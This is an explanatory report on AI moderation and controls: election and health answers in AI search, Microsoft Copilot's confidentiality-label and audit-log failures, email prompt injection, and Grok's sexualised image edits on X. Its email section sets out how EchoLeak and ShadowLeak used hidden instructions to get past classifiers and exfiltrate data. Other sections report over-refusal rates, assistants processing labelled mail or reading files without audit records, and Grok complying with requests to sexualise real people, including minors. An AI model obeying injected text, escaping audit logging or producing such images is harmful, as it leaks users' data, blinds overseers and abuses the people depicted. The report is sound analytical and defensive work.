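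A moderation rate also counts every refusal equally, even if the blocked answer would have been correct. When Copilot answered AlgorithmWatch's questions, only about 5–10% of the answers contained clear factual errors. If the blocked answers would have been just as good, the block suppressed 9 to 19 answers without clear errors for every one with an error. The blocked answers may have been worse, because they covered a different mix of subjects. Copilot refused about 80% of questions about election procedures, but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. A block with that pattern does little to protect candidates from fabricated scandals.

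A low blocking rate does not mean the answers are good. ChatGPT, which blocked nothing in the AI Forensics test, wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

Some replies combine a refusal with an answer. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties, a European civil rights network, found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave political advice even after telling users that they couldn't. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues count outright refusals separately from "soft" moderation, which includes evasive and partial answers. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions in 13 languages. Soft moderation, which a count of outright refusals would miss, appeared in 14.3% of replies in the German tests and 24.9% in the Zulu tests.

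Bing's ordinary results had no block on election questions, so Copilot's block was a new control for a new feature. A fall in Copilot's moderation rate, even an accidental one, would therefore not by itself be a regression from the old Bing. The AI Forensics audit provides no baseline because it did not measure how often the ordinary results misinformed voters.

### Election answers in 2025 and 2026

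Google's AI Overviews once seemed to avoid elections. Search Engine Journal reported on an industry study, from when OpenAI's search tool was still called SearchGPT, that found no AI Overviews for search terms containing "election" or "president". In May 2026, the ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, published Shir Weinbrand's finding that nearly half of the political and news searches in her study produced an AI Overview. Her sample covers more than elections, so comparing the two studies doesn't precisely measure the change. But her result is hard to reconcile with Google's public suggestions that it would limit the feature on hard news.

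Google's decisions about when to withhold a summary can also look arbitrary. Gülen (2025), in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries*, reported that Google showed no AI Overview for a question about whether Donald Trump had signs of dementia but showed them for similar questions about Joe Biden and Barack Obama. Google says it tries not to show summaries on highly sensitive topics, but that reason seems to apply to all three men. AlgorithmWatch's 2026 audit of 4,480 election searches also found that AI Overviews appeared inconsistently, according to Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026).

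Google changed how it handled voting questions while States United, a US nonprofit, was collecting its answers to them. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the nonprofit's researchers asked Google how to register, when elections would take place and similar questions. In September 2025, 6.9% of Google's 216 answers contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors, but they used more types of question in fewer states, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

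Around 2 February, during the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries about voting with lists of links. The earlier summaries averaged about 225 words, while the new responses contained nine words and the links. Summaries returned on a few days and then disappeared again. Spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries, which suggests Google was restricting election answers specifically.

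States United considers this a loss for voters. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. That comparison exaggerates the loss because it counts mentions in the explanatory text, which the new responses lacked. In private browsing sessions, the lists still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. The researchers also asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer mentioned making AI search more profitable, but a model's explanation is poor evidence of its owner's motives.

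By September 2026 Google was adding tools to AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini that provide polling places and registration deadlines from official sources, and live results from the Associated Press (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). If the tools display this data directly, Google no longer has to either refuse these questions or rely on text written by the model. The announcement includes no error rates.

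Tests of the underlying models suggest why a company might prefer official data. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on 15 voting questions for each of ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete and 12% were outdated or wrong, compared with 55% and 18% in Spanish. Most of the Spanish shortfall came from omissions, such as a missing deadline, that could still prevent someone from voting. Copilot's block had also worked best in English in 2024.

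The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so these figures probably overstate the national error rate. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the companies' consumer safeguards. The models did much better with false claims about elections, rebutting 91% of them in English and 89% in Spanish without refusing to discuss the subject.

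Estimates of the error rate vary widely. The company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A few months earlier, States United found no factual errors in its second round of testing. The two studies tested different products with different questions, so neither figure is a general error rate for AI search.

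### Health answers that Google withdrew

In early January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into medical advice in AI Overviews. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Standard advice is the opposite, and specialists warned that following the summary could increase patients' risk of death, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another summary wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and the mental health charity Mind called some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous advice", according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026).

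The last example is surprising because the industry study that found no election summaries also found that Google seemed to avoid AI Overviews on mental health and eating disorders. Either Google had relaxed that restriction or some questions were getting past it.

Google disputed *The Guardian*'s investigation. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and its summaries linked to reputable sources. It also said the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and their accuracy was on par with featured snippets.

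On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had withdrawn the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. The summaries had listed numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with liver disease might wrongly conclude that a result was normal and delay further care.

Gizmodo (2026), in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, confirmed that both summaries were gone and that short excerpts from ordinary search results had replaced them. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google added that it makes broad improvements when summaries lack context and acts under its policies where appropriate.

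Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, and slightly reworded questions could still produce them, according to an Android Authority report cited in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Like a list of banned web addresses, a block on exact phrases misses small variations.

The cancer charity Eve Appeal found that Google's summary changed when it repeated the same search, so one accurate result doesn't prove that Google has fixed an answer. The Guardian's examples show that dangerous errors occurred, but not how common they are, because journalists look for bad answers.

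In a test on children's accounts later in 2026, Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) notes that Google's guidelines set a higher standard for subjects that could significantly affect someone's health.

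### Comparison with featured snippets

Google's comparison of its AI answers with featured snippets is a relevant defence, because featured snippets are an older feature that also placed an answer above the links. Hu and colleagues' study of pregnancy and baby care questions can be used to partly check the comparison. They ran 1,508 questions from a New York internet address on 8 and 9 April 2025 and recorded both the AI answers and the featured snippets.

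Warnings were rare in both AI Overviews and the older featured snippets. About 11% of AI Overviews advised or suggested consulting a health professional, slightly better than the 7% for featured snippets. The researchers acknowledge that no standard exists for which questions need a warning, and many probably don't.

The earlier industry study found such disclaimers in 83% of health-related AI Overviews. That is too far from 11% to treat the two figures as measurements of the same thing. The studies used different questions at different times, and may have counted different kinds of notice.

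AI Overviews also appeared more often, on 84% of the results pages compared with 33% for snippets. Applying the warning rates to those totals gives roughly 1,140 AI Overviews and 455 snippets without a warning. So even if AI Overviews carry warnings slightly more often, users may see many more answers without one. This isn't an exact comparison of Google before and after AI, since some AI Overviews may have replaced snippets.

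The two features appeared together on 322 pages, and their answers were inconsistent on about a third of them. More than half of the inconsistencies involved numbers, such as different recommended times. Direct contradictions were much rarer but could be serious. For example, the two features gave conflicting guidance on eating feta cheese during pregnancy, when a listeria infection can cause miscarriage.

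Hu and colleagues didn't check the answers against medical evidence, so their study doesn't show which feature was wrong when the two conflicted, or whether they are equally accurate, as Google claims. Even if they are, the AI feature will give more wrong answers in total because it appears more than twice as often.

AI Overviews cited worse sources than snippets but considerably better ones than the ordinary links below them, so whether source quality declined depends on which older feature is the baseline. Among the most frequently cited websites, low-credibility sources such as social media and online shops made up 17% of citations in AI Overviews, 9% in snippets and 35% in the ordinary links.

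### Refusing too often or answering wrongly

Any classifier that blocks a topic will stop some harmless answers and let some harmful ones through. Lowering the threshold for blocking lets fewer harmful answers through but stops more harmless ones, a trade-off that Romano and colleagues describe as inherent.

Unnecessary refusals can affect some users more than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked models for politically critical material such as flyers and poems. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions but only 14% of those about permissive ones. Critics of repressive governments were therefore more likely to be refused, although they may have fewer other places to publish or find such criticism.

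A search engine can set a low threshold for withholding AI summaries on questions where a small error could do serious harm, such as how to interpret a liver test, because it can show its ordinary results instead. But those results have their own risks. When Google withdrew the two liver summaries, users saw short excerpts from websites, and in Hu and colleagues' study 93% of featured snippets carried no advice to consult a professional.

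A company can reduce both errors by restricting the form of the answer instead of the whole subject. If a user asks where to vote, it can display the official polling place record. If a patient asks about a liver test, it can explain why laboratories use different ranges and direct them to the range printed on their report. Both approaches still depend on the classifier to recognise the question when a user words it differently or asks it in Greek.

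## Confidentiality labels, audit logs and spam filters in email and office assistants

Customers set some of the rules for AI in email and office software, whereas search companies alone decide which election and health questions their AI will answer. A law firm can label a document "Confidential", forbid software from processing it, and rely on a log to show who opened it. If the firm adds an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant has to follow those rules and the log has to record which documents it reads.

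### What the assistant can read

Copilot still retrieves only content that the user has permission to open. But many employees can open far more than their employer intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

Before AI assistants, an employee might have needed hours to find a badly protected salary list. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that permission systems depended on this friction to deter curious people, and that software doesn't get tired or frustrated. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so Bargury has an interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. When an assistant finds the list, no control has failed,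 because the employee could always have opened it, but the firm has lost the unwritten protection of the list being hard to find.

Labels and data loss prevention (DLP) rules can add a second restriction, but a label alone may not keep Copilot out of a document. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can still read a library of board papers through a project group from three years ago. The papers are labelled "Highly Confidential", but Copilot will summarise them for the analyst unless the firm has also set up a control that acts on the label. That control can be encryption that withholds the right to extract text, or a DLP rule written for Copilot, which requires one of Microsoft's premium licences or an add-on.

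Microsoft previewed this DLP rule for labelled emails in June 2025 and planned a general release for August (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says the rule covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025 and excludes calendar invitations. It also can't check files that employees upload directly into a prompt.

Even when the rule works, Copilot may still list a labelled item as a source, and a title such as "Leeds office closure" could reveal the secret by itself. Copilot also displays a notice that company policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that companies can now link that notice to their own explanation.

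### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled as confidential, despite data loss prevention rules meant to stop this. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. In an advisory dated 3 February, it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders appeared unaffected.

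Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. On 10 February the fix was still spreading across its servers, and the company expected to finish by its next update on the 24th. It also contacted some affected customers to check that the fix worked. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft hadn't said how many customers the fault affected. Britain's National Health Service reportedly logged the problem internally.

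It's unclear how long Copilot had been breaking the rule. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators, called for a post-incident report and asked whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. If it dated from the planned general release in August 2025, labelled messages could have been exposed to Copilot for about five months before customers complained. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* says Microsoft dated the problem to late January. That would suggest that a working control broke, but the date may only reflect when customers noticed.

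After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot Chat by sending an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled Confidential, and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of its sensitivity.

Sending the email put a copy in Sent Items, so the test covered one of the two folders where the rule had failed. But it used only one message, and the fix had already reached the writer's account, so there was no result from before the fix for comparison. The writer noted that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, which makes it an obvious folder for Microsoft to have tested before release.

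### What Microsoft's defence leaves open

Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The affected folders were the users' own, and Copilot still worked with each user's permissions, so a receptionist, for example, couldn't use the fault to read the finance director's drafts.

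But the DLP rule restricts what Copilot may process, even for someone who is entitled to read the message. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* therefore calls Microsoft's statement technically true but beside the point. Suppose a law firm promises a client that no AI tool will process the papers for a merger. If a partner asks Copilot to summarise the week's correspondence and the summary includes the merger, the firm has broken its promise, even though the partner was entitled to read all of it.

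Some organisations treat AI processing itself as a risk. In the week that the press covered the fault, the European Parliament reportedly switched off the AI tools that came with its employees' devices. According to Willing, its IT department feared that the tools could send confidential messages to cloud servers.

The two folders may also contain text written by other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in them, including incoming messages. If so, the fault may have affected clients and colleagues who had never used Copilot.

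Microsoft's statement also doesn't cover what users did with the summaries. Someone could have pasted one into an unlabelled email without realising it came from a confidential message.

CW1226324 was clearly a control failure rather than a policy change, because Microsoft's notice described the emails as "incorrectly processed". It is less clear whether it was a regression from ordinary Outlook, because the rule that failed was new and written for Copilot, so Outlook before Copilot has no failure rate to compare.

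### One label, different effects

Microsoft documents that its labels don't work the same way everywhere. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* argues that this inconsistency allowed the fault to surface, but the cause Microsoft gave, a code error affecting two folders, doesn't support that explanation.

The Microsoft documentation that Willing quotes concerns a separate label setting, which stops several Office programs from sending a document's content for analysis. Microsoft warns that the content remains available to Copilot elsewhere, including in Copilot Chat and in Teams, its workplace chat program. The gap may be smaller in practice, as Bertram reports that the trade site Practical 365 tested the setting and found that Copilot Chat could cite a protected document but couldn't summarise it.

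Administrators can turn this setting on only by typing commands, because it isn't in the usual control panel. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it would extend the setting from some to all of the online features that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. But the setting also disables checks for possible breaches of DLP rules in the older version of Outlook. A firm that uses it to keep Copilot out of a document may therefore lose a warning that would have stopped an employee from emailing the document to the wrong person.

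Microsoft lists many other exceptions, including these:

| Where the content is | What happens to the protection |
|---|---|
| Teams meeting chats and channel chats | Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect them |
| Files in a labelled team or site | The files don't inherit the label of the team or site |
| Calendar invitations | The label covers the body of the invitation but not its date, time or recipients |
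| An encrypted document open in the Edge browser | Copilot can use the text even if the user has no right to extract it, unless the firm applies DLP in Edge |

The most serious exception involves Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a shared Teams channel. It checks whether the person asking has the right to extract text from a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel does, so it can summarise a file for colleagues who have no permission to open it. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules can't prevent this, and neither can information barriers, which companies use to stop certain groups from sharing information with each other.

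Microsoft warns the person who asks and lets administrators turn Channel Agent off, but Channel Agent is still a clearer regression than CW1226324. Each person needs permission to open the file itself, but one person's permission can be enough for everyone in the channel to see its contents there. Microsoft's defence in the CW1226324 case, that users saw only what they were entitled to see, would not work here.

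Microsoft is slowly closing some gaps. It planned to extend the DLP rule by May 2026 to labelled Office files in all storage locations, including an employee's own computer, but changed the timeline again on 9 June, according to its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). Unlabelled sensitive files are harder to protect, because a rule that looks for labels can't find them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control to keep them out of its Cowork assistant's answers, with release estimated for January 2027.

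### Files read without a log entry

Companies use audit logs to find out who opened a file and when. When an employee opens a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, the log records it. If Copilot reads the document for the employee, the log should contain a Copilot entry that identifies the file.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the audit log and found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a record of it. A user could also cause this deliberately with a simple request, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

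Korman reported the problem that day, and Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability. On 14 August it told Korman that it didn't plan to disclose the problem to customers. Korman later learned that Bargury had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) described a similar request that, after the fix, produced a complete record of the files Copilot had used. This was again a single check, but an independent one.

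The audit gap was a regression because opening a file directly left a record, while reading it through Copilot might not. The gap matters most when a company has to prove what happened. Korman gives the example of an employee who takes files before leaving to start a competitor. Healthcare companies may also rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

A missing entry is hard to notice because the log looks the same as it would if nobody had opened the file. In a lawsuit, a company could mistakenly tell the court that a former employee never accessed a document, and its own log would support the claim. The fix didn't identify which earlier entries were missing. Companies that never heard about the flaw have no reason to doubt their records from before August 2025.

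Complete audit logs also have legal consequences. The law firm Redgrave points out that if a log shows Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them as potentially relevant. Copilot may have opened some of them only briefly while looking for an answer.

Microsoft says a Copilot audit record should now identify the files and emails Copilot used, their labels and any policy that blocked access. In principle, a company could search these records for labelled emails that Copilot read during the January 2026 fault. The records don't contain the text of users' questions or Copilot's answers, which investigators have to retrieve with a separate legal search tool.

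Audit logs still miss some Copilot activity. Microsoft says that auditing doesn't capture Copilot's references to Teams meeting transcripts, and that Copilot in Teams has no auditing if transcripts are off. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot activity can also disappear silently from a security team's monitoring if nobody has subscribed to the right log feed.

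### Instructions hidden in incoming email

An inbox also contains text from strangers, and an assistant may treat some of it as instructions. Retrieved emails go into the same prompt as the user's question and the company's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only summarise. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

A sender can hide text in an email so that the recipient sees an ordinary message but the software still extracts the hidden text. If a user asks for a summary of what looks like a newsletter, the hidden text could lead the assistant to add a false warning about the user's bank account. The warning would appear in the assistant's own window, where the user might trust it more than an email from a stranger.

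Hidden text can also expose data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker needed only to send an employee one email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the employee, the hidden text could steer it into collecting confidential information from elsewhere. The information would then go to the attacker as soon as Copilot's answer appeared on the screen.

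Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or attachment, although they did have to use Copilot. To guard against this kind of attack, Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for links in answers and restrictions on where the app could load images from, but the researchers found a way past all of them. The permission system did not stop the attack either, because Copilot was reading only what the employee could read.

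Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers didn't need to do anything. It reported no known use of the flaw against customers, so EchoLeak shows only that such a theft was possible.

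A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could lead the feature to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The research service, not the user's computer, sent the data, so an employer monitoring its own network might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

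Assistants could still leak data after these repairs. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click.

### Why a spam filter can miss the attack

Spam filters look for signs that a message could harm or deceive a person, and an email written to steer an assistant may have none of them. The EchoLeak email was plain text that resembled ordinary business correspondence. Reddy and Gujral assume that standard filters would deliver such a message, but they did not test this on a range of filters.

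User reports are also less useful, because people report scams that look wrong to them and they can't see the hidden text. That text may not take effect until weeks after the filter lets the message through, when an employee asks a question that brings it into a prompt.

Microsoft trained a classifier to look for instructions aimed at models, but such instructions have no fixed format. "Please collect the project files" could be an attack or a normal request from a manager, so a strict classifier would block some legitimate email.

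Even scams that contain no hidden instructions can become more convincing when an assistant summarises them. If a fake invoice gets past the filter, the recipient might notice the misspelt company name and the odd sender address. A summary could leave out both warning signs and reduce the message to "Your supplier asks you to pay a revised invoice by Friday".

Microsoft now offers a blunter control that keeps emails from external senders out of Copilot. It has been in preview since June 2026 and is off by default. In November, Microsoft postponed general release from early 2027 to June 2027, according to *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). Employees at a firm that turns it on can no longer use Copilot to check a delivery date in a supplier's email.

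Reddy and Gujral propose marking external text in the prompt and instructing the model not to follow commands in it. This would keep the supplier's email available, but the protection would depend on the model obeying the instruction. Microsoft's control avoids that weakness for external email, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account, because messages from that account would count as internal.

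## Image generation inside a social feed: Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X (formerly Twitter), also answers in public, whereas an office assistant usually shows its answer only to the employee who asked. A user who mentions @grok under a post gets a reply in the same thread. In late December 2025, many of those replies began to contain sexualised edits of photographs that other people had posted. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so it was responsible for moderating the pictures it generated.

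### How X moderates an upload

Suppose a man uploads a nude photograph of his former girlfriend. According to X's *United Kingdom Online Safety Information*, software compares uploaded media with hashes of known child abuse images. This photograph shows an adult, so it doesn't match. Machine learning models and simpler rules, such as keyword lists, look for other violations and either act automatically or send the post to a human reviewer. X trains its abuse model on violations it has already detected, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025). If the software misses the photograph, it stays online until somebody reports it and a moderator removes it. X can then suspend the man's account.

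Hash matching catches a lot of known abuse material. Belanger (2026) reports in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* that X suspended more than 4.5 million accounts in a year under a system that finds most child abuse imagery by hash matching.

X's record on intimate images of adults was much worse, even before Grok could edit photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which researchers reported such images to X. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

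Most of this system fails to catch Grok's pictures. Hash matching misses them because they are new. Grok's own account posts them, and the person who requested them never uploaded a file. Each picture is public as soon as Grok replies, so a moderator who acts on a user's report cannot prevent its publication.

Fontana and colleagues write that making and spreading a fake intimate image used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere. On X, the tool and often the photograph are already there, and generating the picture also publishes it.

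In one respect, though, X could stop these pictures more easily than ordinary uploads, because its systems had the request, the original photograph and the result before anyone else could see the picture. X could have refused the request or checked the output, but doing so requires a control on generation, which upload moderation doesn't include.

### X's rules in late 2025

X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) prohibited users from trying to "post or share" intimate images produced or distributed without the subject's consent. Its examples included an image that puts a person's face on someone else's nude body, so the rule already covered some fakes. X included the same text in its April 2025 report to California. The current version dates from August 2026, so the older one was probably still in force when Grok's edits spread.

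The penalty for the worst violations was immediate and permanent suspension of the "original poster". Taken literally, X would have had to suspend Grok.

The policy also dealt mainly with nudity and explicit images, and it is doubtful whether it covered an edit that put a clothed woman in a bikini. X did not list manipulated images among the types that anyone could report. For those, X might need to hear from the person pictured, who might not know the image existed.

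X's *Child safety* (2024) policy explicitly covers "generative AI media". It bans sexually explicit or suggestive depictions of anyone under 18, as well as requests for them. In most cases X permanently suspends users who break the rule, and it reports accounts that share such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### The image-editing episode

Grok's image generator had included a "spicy" mode for adult content since July 2025 (Duong, 2026, *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*). In December, image generation and editing became available to all users. They could mention @grok under a photograph and describe a change, or use a new edit button on posted images (Roboin, 2026, *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*). They didn't need permission from the person in the photograph.

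On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the tool rose sharply. From then until 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

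In its first official response, on 3 January, X put the responsibility on users. The company said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts involved, and that anyone who used Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X announced no change to Grok. Belanger pointed out that an apology circulating at the time had come from the chatbot, not the company.

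X restricted the feature twice in the following days. It limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January, according to other reports. This made users easier to identify but didn't block any particular image.

On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. DW reported that the same statement said X was blocking the generation of such images where they are illegal. The Record found it unclear which blocks applied everywhere and which applied only in some countries. The worldwide block may have covered edits to existing photographs, while the local one covered new pictures of real people.

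X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* reports that he also said Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults.

Several governments and the European Commission opened investigations. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) considers the Commission's investigation a critical test of the Act.

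### How many sexualised images Grok posted

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This is the most widely quoted estimate. Conger and colleagues made a separate count for the New York Times. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) includes an earlier count.

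| Count | Images posted | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised. It then applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample of this size, sampling error would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on 101 images, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

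Classification errors could matter more than sampling error. CCDH's published table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, but a spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. It isn't clear how many of the 20,000 images a person checked. It is also difficult to estimate someone's age from a picture, especially if they are a teenager.

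CCDH's broad definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. The analysis didn't account for prompts or consent, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the total could include a woman who asked Grok to show her in a swimsuit. The three million is an estimate of how many images looked sexual, and the number that broke X's rules was probably lower.

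The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It applied the resulting share to the 4.4 million images and estimated that 1.8 million were sexual images of women, a figure it called conservative. The Times counted only images of women, which could account for much of the gap between its figure and CCDH's.

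In AI Forensics' sample, about 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. That suggests roughly 43% of all the images showed a woman in minimal attire, close to the Times' 41%. AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure isn't comparable with CCDH's 0.5% for children, because it included 18-year-olds and wasn't limited to sexualised images.

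According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's estimate works out much higher, at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks counted only images in the stream it was watching and called its figure conservative.

None of these studies measured how often users themselves uploaded sexual images made without consent, so nobody can calculate how much worse Grok made X's problem with such images. That problem existed before this episode and went well beyond Grok, as Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X*, written for AlgorithmWatch.

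### What testers found after the restrictions

The restrictions had a large effect on X itself. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of that fall must have come before X announced its editing block on the 14th. Limiting the feature to subscribers would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the sexualised share, so X had probably already added other filters, unless paying users asked for different things.

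Several reports the next day suggested the editing block wasn't yet working fully, according to The Washington Times (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Grok's separate app and website remained much more permissive. AI Forensics found that they could produce full nudity and sexual acts. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves, telling it that the people pictured hadn't consented. Between 14 and 16 January it complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. The test was small and the reporters were trying to provoke failures, but it shows that a control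 on Grok's public account didn't apply to private chats.

X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site. That is only about 29 images, but researchers had found them by sampling public posts, and X's child safety rule already covered them when they were posted.

Fontana and colleagues made the most careful measurement of what remained. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a generated image they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of the flagged cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person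 in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

The difference between CCDH's 65% and the 3% from Fontana and colleagues doesn't show that X had reduced the problem. CCDH counted any image that looked sexual, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a matching result. Their data also begin after the restrictions, so they can't show a change from before. They do show that X's measures had not stopped Grok from producing these images in public.

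In the study, about 60% of the confirmed conversations involved making clothing more revealing, and users often combined several changes. A request to alter a pose or an outfit may look harmless without the photograph it applies to, so a filter that searches only for explicit words would let many such requests through.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers classified nearly a quarter as private individuals, but that share is uncertain because their model assigned people's public roles correctly in only 52% of the cases they checked.

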